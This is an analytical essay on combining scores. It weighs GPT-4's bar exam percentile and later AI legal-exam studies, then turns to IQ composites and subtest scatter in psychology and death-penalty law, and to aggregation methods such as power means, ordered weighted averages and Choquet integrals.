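In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated Uniform Bar Examination, around the 90th percentile of candidates, while the previous model, GPT-3.5, scored 213, around the 10th. Daniel Martin Katz, Michael Bommarito and colleagues ran the test. ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* gives their figure as 297, above Arizona's high cutoff of 273.

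Martínez accepted the score for the sake of argument and asked where it would rank. NCBE publishes no percentiles for the examination, and the only source he could find for the "90th percentile" was a chart of the kind Illinois once published for its February sitting. Most February candidates have already failed in July. In Illinois in February 2021, for example, 426 of 710 were repeating the examination. The table shows how GPT-4's percentile falls as the comparison group gets stronger.

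| Compared with | Whole examination | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th to 48th | 69th | 15th |

The last two rows are estimates. Martínez assumed that scores follow a normal distribution and worked out its mean and spread from published averages and New York's pass rate. He gives both 45 and 48 for the whole examination among those who passed.

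Martínez's estimate that GPT-4 scored at the 15th percentile of those who passed is probably a little low for the written half. It excludes everyone who scored below 135 on that half, as if they had all failed. Under the real rule some of them pass, because their multiple-choice scores make up for their essays. If the two halves correlate at 0.7, GPT-4's written score of 140 would be near the 20th percentile of those who passed, which is still poor.

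Martínez also doubts the essay score of 140. State graders work from a detailed rubric, go through training and practise on a shared set of essays until their marks agree. Katz and colleagues were lawyers but reported no such training. They compared GPT-4's essays with successful answers that Maryland had published, and at first they knew which essays were GPT-4's. When Martínez repeated the multiple-choice half, GPT-4 got 75.6 per cent of answers right, against 75.7 per cent in the original test. The original researchers reject his conclusion about the percentile (VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*).

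The dispute over the essays hardly affects whether GPT-4 passed. With 158 on the multiple-choice half, it needed only 112 on the written half to pass in Texas, and by Martínez's estimates about 96 per cent of first-time candidates score higher than that. If Texas instead required 135 on each half, GPT-4 would have passed the written half by only five points, and how the researchers graded its essays would have mattered a great deal.

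*Caveat Lector* (2024) raises another doubt, that GPT-4 had probably seen all the earlier bar questions and their answers during training. It says OpenAI did not document whether anyone had checked the bar examination for this. But the *GPT-4 Technical Report* describes a check. For each examination, OpenAI also ran a version without the questions the model had seen, and reported the lower of the two scores. That version could still include questions similar to ones the model had seen, testing the same legal rule, though human candidates also practise on old papers.

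### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later tests have used bar and judicial examinations in several countries, and the researchers applied different amounts of the official rule.

Shin (2026), in *Self-Verification is All You Need To Pass The Japanese Bar Examination*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on multiple-choice papers from 2019 to 2023 and tested it on the 2024 paper. The model answered each question and then checked its own answer. Shin used the official scoring, under which some groups of five questions are worth four points in total, with half the credit lost for one wrong answer and all of it for two. The model averaged 94.7 over three runs, above that year's cutoff of 93. It also cleared the minimum in all three subjects, though by only about two points in constitutional law.

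This is a pass under the official rule, but it covers only the first stage, and the title claims more. The margin is small, and this was the best of nine set-ups that Shin compared on the same exam paper.

The essays come in the second stage. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026) tested GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus on 21 essay questions from 2021 to 2023, using three kinds of prompt for each question. Seven law lecturers, one for each subject, marked the answers. The average was 25.6 out of 100, and none of the 189 answers was rated excellent.

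Choi and colleagues treat 25 as the score below which a candidate automatically fails. The ministry applies that minimum to groups of subjects, so a high score in one subject can make up for a low score in another within the same group. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt, only Claude 3 Opus with sample answers and the text of the relevant statutes in its prompt has average scores that reach the minimum in all three compulsory groups. It scored only 14.7 on civil law, but its 47 on commercial law and 27.3 on civil procedure brought that group above the minimum. Its overall average of 37.1 was still in the range that the examination's grading policy calls poor, and Choi and colleagues did not calculate a final total to compare with the ministry's cutoff.

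*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to copying a real examination. It gave three models the Polish examination that selects members of the National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. The models answered 50 test questions and wrote a judgment on a case under the same conditions as the human candidates, and the official committee marked the results. The models did satisfactorily on the knowledge test, but none passed the written part.

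Two other projects used real pass marks but marked the answers automatically. In *GreekBarBench* (2025), 11 of 13 models reached the Greek pass mark of 6 out of 10, and the best scored 8.4. *Automatic Legal Writing Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) used the written stage of the Brazilian bar examination. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed all 21 papers, GPT-4o passed 18 and Qwen2.5-72B passed 5.

| Examination | What the models sat | Cutoffs | Who marked | Result |
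|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2023 | Everything | Official | Answer key, and researchers for the essays | Pass |
| Japan, first stage | Multiple choice | Official, with subject minimums | Answer key | Pass by about two points |
| Japan, second stage | Compulsory essay subjects | Official minimums only | Law lecturers | One set-up in nine reaches the minimums |
| Poland | Knowledge test and written judgment | Official | Official committee | All fail the written part |
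| Greece | Free-text answers | Official | Automatic | 11 of 13 models pass |
| Brazil | Written stage | Official | Automatic | 21, 18 and 5 passes out of 21 |

Models usually passed written papers marked by software and did badly on those marked by independent experts. The table cannot show that the marking caused this, because the countries, papers and models also differ. The Polish study gives more direct evidence. Karp and colleagues had the same answers marked both ways, and the software's marks often differed from the committee's. The Brazilian project calls for a study with official examiners.

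The models in these tests date from 2024 and 2025. AI companies have since released much stronger ones, so the failures are weak evidence of how the best systems of late 2026 would score.

### From passing to practising

A licensing examination covers a small part of a profession's work. A bar candidate spends two days answering questions and never has to win a reluctant client's trust or notice that a case has changed over six months. Boards accept this because, in people, the score is a sign of other abilities. Someone who can work through a long legal problem under time pressure can usually read a contract carefully too. People who score above the cutoff tend to be good enough to begin practicing.

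Even in people, a test score is an imperfect sign of competence. Hiring tests predict job performance only modestly, and Martínez doubts that the bar examination is a good measure of a lawyer. It covers general rules that are not the law of any particular state, and answering multiple-choice questions is not part of a lawyer's work.

Most boards require more than a passing score. Candidates for the CPA licence must also meet education, experience and ethics requirements, according to This Way to CPA. Doctors usually take Step 3 during residency, when they treat patients under supervision (Ramirez, in *USMLE Step 3 Scoring*). In Japan, passing the bar examination only admits a candidate to a training programme run by the Supreme Court's institute. The Polish chamber requires five years of experience before candidates can sit its examination. American lawyers are the main exception, since most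 states require a law degree but no supervised practice.

Skill in one area is much weaker evidence of skill in another when the candidate is an AI system. By OpenAI's estimate, GPT-4 scored around the 90th percentile on the bar examination, but it scored 30 out of 150 on the AMC 10, a mathematics contest for pupils in the tenth grade or below, where a blank paper earns 37.5. OpenAI's figures also put GPT-4 80 percentile points above GPT-3.5 on the bar examination and 40 above it on the law school admission test, but no higher on the writing section of the graduate school admission test. Few people could improve that much on the bar examination without also writing better.

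Better models tend to be better at many things at once, and GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on most of the examinations that OpenAI tried. This pattern helps a buyer choose between two models, but it does not show that a model scoring 298 has the untested abilities of a person scoring 298, which anyone applying the cutoff to a model has to assume.

Training for the test can also raise a model's score without making it much more useful. In Shin's experiment, GPT-4.1 scored 67 before any training and 92.3 after training on complete past papers, without checking its own answers. It scored 64 after training on a larger set of true-or-false statements from the same examination. Shin concludes that the full questions taught the model to weigh several statements together. That may be right, but clients' problems do not come in the examination's format, and the scores do not show how much of the gain would carry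 over to them.

A model has not been through a residency or an apprenticeship. Its developers train it on a huge amount of text, including much of what a trainee would read, but nobody has spent years watching it handle real cases and correcting it before it works for clients. An employer could arrange something similar by giving a model real work, having a qualified person check all of it and keeping a record of the errors. That record would be better evidence than an examination result, at least for the kind of work it covers.

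A defender of the examinations could reply that some of them test tasks from the job itself. Drafting a memo from a file of documents is ordinary work for a junior lawyer, so a model that does it well has shown a useful skill, whatever its other abilities. Schwartz describes the NextGen examination as a test of research, analysis, drafting and client counselling. Martínez objects that GPT-4 in effect sat a closed-book examination with the book open. This is a fair criticism of its percentile, but practising lawyers can look things up too.

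This reply works best for the tasks on the paper, but even there a total can hide a serious fault. Choi and colleagues had a law graduate check every law and court decision the models cited. About 15 per cent of the 2,575 references to laws and 67 per cent of the 441 references to earlier decisions were false. The model o3 got between 23 and 35 per cent of its references wrong, depending on the prompt, while GPT-4o got only 10 to 12 per cent wrong. Yet the lecturers gave o3 about 30 points on average and GPT-4o about 17, because they marked each answer as a whole and the rest of o3's reasoning was better. An invented precedent can do real damage in court even when the rest of the lawyer's argument is good, so a law firm might reasonably treat it as grounds for a veto.

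Many practical decisions depend on how well a model does a particular task rather than on whether it passes the whole examination. Poland's Public Procurement Office started the study to find out where models could help the chamber's members, for example by searching documents or finding earlier rulings. Besides the examination, Karp and colleagues set out to test the models on narrow questions with definite answers, such as whether an appeal arrived too late. A model that cannot write an acceptable judgment might still be reliable enough to check deadlines.

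## When an IQ total should not be interpreted

Like a bar examination score, an IQ is compensatory, but many psychologists limit how much compensation they accept. They learn in training that if a person's part scores differ too much, the total is meaningless and they should report the parts instead. Researchers disagree about whether this limit has any basis.

### Building a full-scale IQ

The Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children (WISC) consists of short tests, called *subtests*, such as defining words or arranging blocks to match a pattern. The examiner compares a child's result on each subtest with the results of a *norm sample*, a large group of children of the same age, and converts it to a scale with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3. In the fifth edition (2014), pairs of subtests give five *index scores*, for verbal comprehension, visual-spatial ability, fluid reasoning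 (solving unfamiliar problems), working memory and processing speed. Seven subtests covering all five areas give the *full-scale IQ*. The index scores and the IQ each have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15.

To find the IQ, the examiner adds up the seven scores and looks up how unusual the sum is in the norm sample. The result generally differs from the average of the indexes. To see why, treat the IQ as an equally weighted sum of the five indexes, and assume that every pair of indexes correlates at 0.5. Take a person who scores 70 on every index, which is two standard deviations below the mean:

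- The five standardised scores add up to 5 × (−2) = −10.
- The variance of the sum is 5 (one for each index) plus 20 × 0.5 (for the correlations), which makes 15. Its standard deviation is √15, or 3.87.
- The sum is therefore 10/3.87 = 2.58 standard deviations below the mean, and the IQ is 100 − 15 × 2.58, or about 61.

The IQ is lower than any of the indexes because fewer people do badly on everything than on one thing. About one person in 44 scores 70 or below on a given index, but only about one in 200 averages 70 or below across all five.

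If *k* indexes correlate with one another at *r*, the IQ is √(*k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)) times as far from 100 as the average of the indexes. For five indexes that correlate at about 0.5, this factor is 1.29. A person with 75 on every index then gets an IQ of 68, so the IQ can be below 70 even when every index is above 70. The IQ depends only on the sum of the indexes, so a person with indexes of 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 gets 61, the same as a person with 70 on every index.

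The same arithmetic applies when a psychologist combines several complete IQ tests, and people often get it wrong. Weber, Becker and colleagues (*Beyond Simple Averaging*, 2026) described a client who scored one, two and three standard deviations above the mean on three tests that correlate at 0.5. They asked 75 people who knew the IQ scale, almost all psychology students, for the client's overall IQ. The answer is 137, but 58 gave the plain average, 130, and nobody mentioned the correlations. In the researchers' simulations, the plain average was off by a mean of 8.7 points, though these included far more extreme scores than a psychologist would normally see.

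### The 23-point rule

*Subtest scatter* is the unevenness of a person's scores on the parts of an intelligence test. Psychologists often measure it as the gap between the highest and lowest index. In *Essentials of WISC-IV Assessment*, a handbook for the previous edition of the test, Dawn Flanagan and Alan Kaufman advise against interpreting the IQ when this gap is at least 1.5 standard deviations (23 points or more). They instead recommend a smaller total that leaves out working memory and processing speed, provided the two remaining indexes are less than 23 points apart.

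Jerome Sattler's textbook warns more vaguely that the total IQ may misrepresent a child whose verbal and performance IQs differ significantly. Fiorello et al. (2002) cite it along with a survey in which 89 per cent of American school psychologists said they used index scores, subtest profiles or both to interpret the WISC.

A 23-point gap between a person's highest and lowest index is common. If scores are normally distributed and every pair of indexes correlates at 0.5, the average gap is 22 points with four indexes and 25 with five. About 42 per cent of people have a gap of at least 23 points with four indexes, and about 54 per cent with five. The rule would therefore discard the IQs of roughly half the population. Adding an index to a test would increase that share, because a new index can widen a person's gap but cannot narrow it.

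### Evidence for and against the rule

The best-known case against interpreting the total for uneven profiles comes from Fiorello, Hale and colleagues (2007), in *Interpreting Intelligence Test Results for Children with Disabilities*. They studied 128 children with learning disabilities, 71 with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder and 29 with traumatic brain injuries. They used regression commonality analysis to predict each child's IQ from the factor scores (broad part scores like the indexes) and to divide the explained variation into the part due to each score alone and the parts that several scores shared. They took the variation shared by all the scores as the measure of general intelligence, found hardly any, and concluded that psychologists should interpret the separate scores.

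The portion of variation shared by all four indexes can be small even when the general factor is strong. Suppose four indexes correlate at 0.5 and a single general factor produces all of the correlation. The general factor then accounts for 80 per cent of the variation in the total. A commonality analysis of the same scores assigns 25 per cent to the four indexes separately, 50 per cent to overlaps between two or three of them, and only 25 per cent to what all four share. A small portion shared by all four is therefore weak evidence that the total measures nothing general. The children were also an unusual group, since uneven abilities are often part of the reason for diagnosing a learning disability.

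Watkins, Glutting and Lei (2007) replied with a more direct test. If scatter makes an IQ meaningless, the IQ should predict school results less well for children with uneven scores. In three samples, of 412 children, 460 children in special education and 136 children, they matched children whose factor scores differed significantly with children whose scores did not, so that the two groups had the same IQs, ages, sex and ethnicity. IQ predicted reading and mathematics scores in all three samples. Knowing how uneven a child's scores were did not significantly improve the predictions, and neither did allowing IQ to count differently for children with uneven scores.

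This is good evidence about moderately uneven profiles but weaker evidence about extreme ones. If two indexes each have a reliability of 0.90, a difference of about 13 points between them is statistically significant, so some of the children classed as uneven probably had gaps well below 23 points. The sample of 136 was also too small to rule out a modest effect.

McGill (2016), in *Invalidating the Full Scale IQ Score*, reached a similar conclusion with a different test, the KABC-II. The data came from 2,025 people aged 7 to 18 in the test's norm sample. Among those with significant variability, the total still predicted school achievement strongly, and the five factor scores added almost nothing. The same pattern holds for uneven profiles on the Wechsler test for adults. Yet according to *Construct Validity of IQ in the Presence of Scatter* (2026), psychologists still often learn that scatter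 makes the IQ "noncohesive", despite a lack of empirical support.

Daniel (2007) also argued that the total measures general ability about as well with scatter as without it, and a simple model shows why. Suppose each index is the sum of a general part, which counts equally in all of them, and a part specific to that index. One child scores 100 on all five indexes, and another scores 130, 115, 100, 85 and 70. The general part raises or lowers every index by the same amount, so the differences among the second child's scores come only from the specific parts. Once the total is known, these differences provide no further information about general ability. The best estimate of general ability is 100 for both children, with a typical error of 6 points if the indexes correlate at 0.5.

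The model assumes that the general factor accounts for most of the variation in the total, which is realistic for people. With five indexes correlated at 0.5, its share is 83 per cent. *How well is psychometric g indexed by global composites?* measured this share in the norm samples of three widely used tests and found 82 to 83 per cent.

Interpreting an IQ total also assumes that the parts add up, so that a weak memory lowers the total by the same amount however good the child's reasoning is. Some psychologists doubt that abilities combine this way. In the process overlap theory of Kovacs and Conway (2016), a test item calls on several mental processes at once, and strength in one kind of process cannot make up for weakness in another that the item also needs. The general factor then summarizes these overlapping demands, rather than being a single ability that causes good scores. If this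 is right, a serious weakness could hold a child back on complicated work more than the total suggests. If this effect were large in reading and mathematics, Watkins and colleagues would have found it.

Hale, Fiorello and colleagues (2007), in *Is the Demise of IQ Interpretation Justified?*, answered their critics with both statistical and clinical arguments, and the clinical ones are stronger. A teacher who wants to help the child with scores from 70 to 130 needs to know whether the 70 is for vocabulary or for processing speed. Extra time in examinations might solve the problem if it is processing speed but do little if it is vocabulary. *Intelligence measures as diagnostic tools for children with specific learning disabilities* found that the gap between a child's General Ability Index (the smaller total described above) and either the full IQ or the index for memory and speed helped to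 distinguish children with learning disabilities from others.

A difference between groups is weaker support for diagnosing an individual. Stuebing and colleagues simulated diagnostic methods that rely on uneven profiles and found many false positives. But none of this makes the total invalid, since it can predict a child's school marks well even when it is the wrong number for planning lessons.

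### IQ scores in death-penalty cases

American courts face a similar problem when they combine a prisoner's IQs from different tests, and the prisoner's life can depend on the rule they use. In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the Supreme Court held that executing people with an intellectual disability violates the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishment. It left the states to decide how to apply the ruling.

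Alabama's definition of intellectual disability is a conjunctive rule. The prisoner has to prove that he has an IQ of 70 or below, that he has substantial problems with everyday functioning, and that both were present before he turned 18.

In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the Court ruled that states applying the IQ criterion must allow for the standard error of measurement. Hall had seven valid scores between 71 and 80, and Florida refused to hear other evidence unless a prisoner had a score of 70 or below. In *Moore v. Texas* (2017), the Court held that a score of 74, with an error range of 69 to 79, required the Texas court to consider how the prisoner coped in daily life.

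Neither decision explained how to combine several scores, which was the issue in the Supreme Court's *Hamm v. Smith* (2026). Joseph Smith was on death row in Alabama for a murder he committed in 1997. He scored 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74 on five IQ tests between 1979 and 2017, according to WHEE's *Supreme Court narrowly spares 'intellectually disabled' murderer from execution*.

At Smith's hearing, the state's expert testified that one has to break an IQ down into its parts, and that the scatter among subtest scores on the test he gave Smith pointed to a learning disability rather than an intellectual disability. The federal district court called it a close case. It considered Smith's school records and everyday functioning along with the scores, and found him intellectually disabled.

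The appeals court at first reasoned that the IQ criterion depended on the lower end of the error range for Smith's lowest score, which was 72 − 3 = 69. This rule favours people who have taken many tests. A prisoner with a true score of 76, tested with a standard error of 3, would have a 16 per cent chance of scoring 73 or below on one test, so that the range reaches 70, but a 58 per cent chance of doing so at least once in five tests. Justice Samuel Alito gave the example of someone with twelve scores, ten from 90 to 100, one in the 80s and one of 71. Under this rule, a court could not reject that person's claim on IQ alone.

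One of the methods Alabama suggested for combining scores, counting only the highest, has the opposite fault. A prisoner with a true score of 68 has a 77 per cent chance of scoring above 70 at least once in five tests and so losing the claim.

The table shows Smith's results under various rules. The composites use the formula for correlated tests, and their ranges extend two standard errors above and below, assuming a standard error of 3 on every test.

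| Way of combining the five scores | Result for Smith |
|---|---|
| Highest score | 78 |
| Average | 74.6 |
| Median | 74 |
| Composite, if the tests correlate at 0.9 | 73.5 (71 to 76) |
| Composite, if the tests correlate at 0.8 | 72.3 (69 to 75) |
| Composite, if the tests correlate at 0.7 | 70.9 (68 to 74) |
| Lowest score, lower end of its range | 69 |

In his dissent, Alito listed three methods he considered reasonable: the composite, the median, and an expert's judgement of where the scores cluster. He wrote that courts could reject a claim if the composite's whole range was above 70, or if the median was above 70 and the error ranges overlapped. Smith's claim therefore fails under the median method. It also fails under the composite method if the tests correlate at 0.9, but at 0.8 the composite's range includes 70 and the court has to look at other evidence, as the district court did.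 Smith took the tests up to 38 years apart, so nobody can be sure how strongly they correlate.

Alito and Justice Sonia Sotomayor also disagreed about which scores to trust. Alito cited psychologists who argue that higher scores are more accurate, because tiredness, anxiety or lack of effort can lower a score and hardly anything can raise it. Sotomayor cited the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities, which argues that when several scores are far below 100, the true score is probably lower still. The association attributes this to regression to the mean, but that pulls estimates towards 100. The composite calculation is a better argument for its conclusion, because with correlations of 0.7, Smith's composite is lower than all five of his scores.

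Alito and Sotomayor disagreed more deeply about whether the three criteria in Alabama's definition can compensate for one another. Alito treated them as separate requirements, so a prisoner who cannot prove an IQ of 70 or below loses, however badly he copes with daily life. Sotomayor relied on a passage in *Hall*, where the Court accepted that a person who scores above 70 may have such severe problems that they function like someone with a lower score. On this view, very poor everyday functioning can make up for an IQ a few points too high. Under the psychologists' manuals, clinicians should not rely on IQ alone, which supports her on diagnosis. But a clinician can revise a diagnosis later, and Alito worried that the verdict would depend on which expert the judge believed.

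On 21 May 2026 the Court dismissed the case without deciding it, leaving the ruling in Smith's favour in place. Justices Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett joined the three liberal justices in the majority, according to Associated Press' *Supreme Court dismisses Alabama's bid to execute inmate with borderline intellectual disability* (2026). Sotomayor explained that no expert at Smith's hearing had calculated a composite, a mean or a median, so the Court had no evidence for choosing among them. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause's Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled* treats how to handle multiple scores as an open question.

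A month later the Court declined to hear the case of Victor Saldaño, a Texas prisoner with four IQ scores. Totenberg (2026) reported in *Supreme Court declines to hear Texas man's intellectual disability case* that he will probably be executed, although experts for both the defence and the state had concluded that he was not eligible for the death penalty.

### Would the defence of the total work for AI?

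The researchers who defend the IQ of a child with uneven scores rely on how abilities correlate in people. The same defence of an AI system's total score, such as an average over ten abilities, would require knowing how those abilities correlate in AI systems. If five abilities correlated at 0.1 instead of 0.5, the general factor would account for 36 per cent of the variation in their total instead of 83 per cent, and most of the variation would reflect the particular abilities the tester had chosen.

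A strong correlation between task scores across all AI systems would not be enough to justify interpreting a total. Newer models tend to be better at many tasks, so a sample that mixes old and new models will show high correlations even if skill at one task barely predicts skill at another among models of the same generation. Buyers usually choose among models of the same generation, so the correlations within a generation are the ones that matter.

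Researchers could also copy the design that Watkins and colleagues used for schoolchildren. They would pair AI systems that have the same total, one with even scores and one with a jagged profile, and give both the same real work. If both did equally well across many pairs and several kinds of work, the total would be a fair summary for that purpose. If the jagged systems did worse, a rule that penalises weak scores would predict their performance better than an average would.

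## Rules with an adjustable degree of compensation

A rule can penalise weak scores without letting the weakest one alone determine the result. Power means, ordered weighted averages and Choquet integrals all have settings that an analyst can adjust between the minimum, which requires every ability, and the maximum, which requires only one.

### Power means

A *power mean* raises each score to an exponent *p*, averages the results, and then reverses the exponent:

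*M* = ((*x*₁^*p* + … + *x*ₙ^*p*)/*n*)^(1/*p*)

An exponent of 1 gives the ordinary mean. As the exponent rises, the highest score dominates the sum and the result approaches the maximum. As it falls far below zero, the lowest score dominates and the result approaches the minimum. The formula is undefined at 0, but as the exponent approaches 0, the result approaches the *geometric mean*, the *n*th root of the product of the *n* scores.

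| Exponent | Name | P | Q | R | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −∞ | Minimum | 20 | 60 | 40 | Q |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 47.1 | 62.9 | 53.0 | Q |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 59.8 | 63.0 | 56.1 | Q |
| 1 | Ordinary mean | 70 | 63 | 60 | P |
| 2 | Quadratic mean | 76.1 | 63.0 | 64.5 | P |
| +∞ | Maximum | 95 | 65 | 100 | R |

Q's result hardly changes with the exponent because its scores are nearly equal. P and Q tie at an exponent of about 0.27. Above that, P ranks first until R overtakes it at about 10. Below the tie, P falls behind Q, and below about −0.4 it also falls behind R.

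The exponent also determines how many points of one ability make up for a point of another. P's knowledge score is 4.75 times its memory score, so a point of memory makes up for 4.75^(1 − *p*) points of knowledge. This is one point under the ordinary mean, 4.75 under the geometric mean and about 23 under the harmonic mean. At an exponent of 2, it is only about a fifth of a point. Exponents above 1 therefore give an uneven profile a higher score than an even one with the same ordinary mean.

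An analyst can find a buyer's exponent by asking what score, the same on all four abilities, would make a system as good as P. If the buyer answers 70, the exponent is 1. An answer of 60 puts it near 0, and 47 puts it near −1. One answer determines the exponent, and questions about other profiles can show whether it describes the buyer's preferences well.

Economists use the same formula to describe how easily one input to production can replace another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) applies it to AI systems, and GPT-5's score depends heavily on the exponent.

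Power means other than the ordinary mean need a scale with a meaningful zero, because moving the zero can change the ranking. Grabisch (1996) lists this as a drawback of the family in *The application of fuzzy integrals in Multicriteria Decision Making*. For example, adding 100 points to every score would make the geometric means 167 for P and 163 for Q, putting P ahead. An advantage of the geometric mean over the ordinary mean is that changing the units of a single test does not affect the ranking. Marking memory out of 200 put Q ahead of P on the ordinary mean, but it multiplies every system's geometric mean by the same factor.

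At an exponent of 0 or below, one score of zero makes the whole result zero, however good the others are. Compromise programming avoids this by applying the exponent to shortfalls from an ideal instead of to the scores. If the ideal is 100 on every ability, a zero counts as a shortfall of 100 and does not cancel the other scores. Higher exponents then allow less compensation, because they magnify the largest shortfalls (Martin and Mazzotta 2018, *Non-monetary valuation using Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*). With the same ideal and the usual exponent of 2, P's average shortfall is 42.3 points and Q's is 37.1, so Q ranks higher.

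### Ordered weighted averaging

Yager (1988), in *On ordered weighted averaging aggregation operators in multicriteria decisionmaking*, proposed attaching weights to positions in the profile instead of to abilities. To compute an *ordered weighted average*, the analyst sorts a system's scores from best to worst, multiplies each by the weight for its position, and adds the products. With weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, P gets

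0.1 × 95 + 0.2 × 90 + 0.3 × 75 + 0.4 × 20 = 58.0.

Q gets 62.1 and R gets 50.5, so Q wins.

Equal weights give the ordinary mean. Putting all the weight on the last position gives the minimum, and putting it on the first gives the maximum. Putting it on the third gives P's third-highest score, 75, which is the highest common cutoff that three of its abilities can reach. The family therefore includes a numerical version of the counting rule.

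Yager's measure of where a set of weights lies between "all" and "any" is called *orness*:

orness = ((*n* − 1)*w*₁ + (*n* − 2)*w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ₋₁)/(*n* − 1)

Orness is 1 for the maximum, 0 for the minimum and 0.5 for the ordinary mean. For the weights above, it is (0.3 + 0.4 + 0.3)/3 = 1/3. *Andness* is 1 minus orness, so here it is 2/3.

Analysts can extend the measure to other rules by averaging a rule's result over all possible profiles and finding where that average falls between the averages for the minimum and the maximum. If all scores are equally likely, the geometric mean of four scores has an orness of about 0.35. It is therefore about as strict as the ordered weighted average above, and the two rules give similar results for P and for Q.

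Two rules with the same orness can give different results. Weights of 1/3 on the best score and 2/3 on the worst also have an orness of 1/3, but they give R 60 and P 45, while the earlier weights put P ahead of R. Dropping the best and worst scores and averaging the rest has an orness of 0.5, like the ordinary mean, but it ignores P's memory score and gives P 82.5. An analyst who has settled on an orness therefore still has to choose the weights. *Elliptical Distributions-Based Weights-Determining Method for OWA Operators* (2018), for example, derives them from a family of distributions that includes the bell curve.

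An ordered weighted average assigns weights to positions in the sorted list of scores, so it cannot make memory matter more than knowledge. It also requires scores that are comparable across abilities, since the analyst has to sort them. When the lowest positions have the largest weights, measurement error lowers the result on average, though less than it lowers the minimum. For example, the system with four true scores of 60 would average about 58 under the weights above, compared with about 55 under the minimum.

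### The Choquet integral

A weighted sum gives each ability a weight, and an ordered weighted average gives each position in the ranked scores a weight. The *Choquet integral*, named after the mathematician Gustave Choquet, gives every set of abilities a weight, so two abilities together can count for less than the sum of their separate weights if they overlap, or for more if they complement each other.

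Grabisch illustrates this with a school that grades students out of 20 in mathematics, physics and literature. The school favours science, so it starts with weights in the ratio 3 : 3 : 2.

| Student | Mathematics | Physics | Literature | Weighted sum | Choquet integral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 16 | 10 | 15.25 | 13.9 |
| B | 10 | 12 | 18 | 12.75 | 13.6 |
| C | 14 | 15 | 15 | 14.63 | 14.9 |

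The weighted sum ranks A first, but the school prefers students without a weak subject. Grabisch argues that the sum rewards A twice for what is nearly the same talent, because students who are good at mathematics are usually good at physics too. He sets these weights:

- mathematics alone or physics alone, 0.45
- literature alone, 0.3
- mathematics and physics together, 0.5, well below the sum of their separate weights
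- literature with either science, 0.9, above the sum of 0.75
- all three subjects, 1

To calculate a student's result, the school starts with the lowest mark, which the student reaches in every subject, and multiplies it by 1. It then goes up through the marks, multiplying each further step by the weight of the subjects in which the student reaches it. A has at least 10 in everything, 6 more points in both sciences and 2 more in mathematics alone:

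10 × 1 + 6 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.45 = 13.9.

C now ranks first, as the school wanted.

### Measuring importance and interaction

Having so many weights makes it hard to see how much a subject matters overall. Literature has the smallest weight on its own but adds a lot to either science. A subject's *Shapley value* is the average amount it adds as the subjects join one at a time in every possible order. Lloyd Shapley devised the measure in 1953 for sharing the gains of cooperation among players in a game. Literature adds 0.3 if it comes first, 0.45 if it comes second and 0.5 if it comes last, so its Shapley value is 0.42. Mathematics and physics each have a value of 0.29.

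Literature is therefore the most important subject overall, although the school meant to favour science. A plain weighted sum with weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 gives A 14.2, B 13.8 and C 14.7, the same order as the Choquet integral. So the example does not show that the school needs weights for sets of subjects. It could have got the ranking it wanted by openly giving literature the largest weight.

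The *interaction index* measures how much more or less two subjects contribute together than separately, averaged over the cases with and without the other subjects. It ranges from −1 to 1. For mathematics and physics it is −0.45, which indicates redundancy. For literature paired with either of those subjects it is 0.10, which indicates slight complementarity.

These interactions allow preferences that no additive model can represent. The table applies the school's weights to four more students.

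| Mathematics | Physics | Literature | Choquet integral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 | 16 | 14.2 |
| 10 | 12 | 18 | 13.6 |
| 20 | 14 | 16 | 17.6 |
| 20 | 12 | 18 | 18.3 |

If two students both score 10 in mathematics, the one who is better at physics ranks higher, but if both score 20, the one who is better at literature does, because the physics score then adds little information beyond the mathematics score. These rankings violate preferential independence, so even an additive model with curved value functions cannot reproduce them.

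The Choquet integral includes the weighted sum and the ordered weighted average as special cases. It can also give one ability a veto. For example, if every set of abilities that excludes memory has a weight of zero, a system's overall score can never exceed its memory score.

The Japanese researchers who first applied such methods used this flexibility in product design. According to Grabisch, Mitsubishi Electric evaluated designs for a small loudspeaker on seven criteria in 1991, using two sets of weights. One set behaved like a disjunctive rule and favoured original designs that could have weak points, while the other was closer to a conjunctive rule and favoured balanced designs for the average consumer.

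### The cost of many weights

For *n* abilities, an analyst has to choose 2ⁿ − 2 set weights, since the weights of the empty set and the full set are always 0 and 1. Three abilities require 6 weights, four require 14 and ten require 1,022. Marichal writes in *Behavioral Analysis of Aggregation in Multicriteria Decision Aid* that the meaning of these weights is not always clear to the people who have to choose them.

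One solution is to estimate the weights from examples that experts have already judged. Grabisch reports that this takes at least *n*!/((*n*/2)!)² examples, which is 252 for ten criteria. He prefers a method that starts from the ordinary mean and changes only the weights that the examples give information about, so it can work with fewer examples.

In 1985 Ishii and Sugeno used a related rule, the Sugeno integral, to predict the strength of wooden beams from four measurements. With 30 examples for each type of wood, their rule did significantly better than a weighted average. But it had 14 adjustable weights and the average had 3, so it should fit the same 30 beams more closely. A better test would compare how well the two rules predict the strength of new beams, since Dawes found that weights fitted to small samples often do worse than equal weights on new cases.

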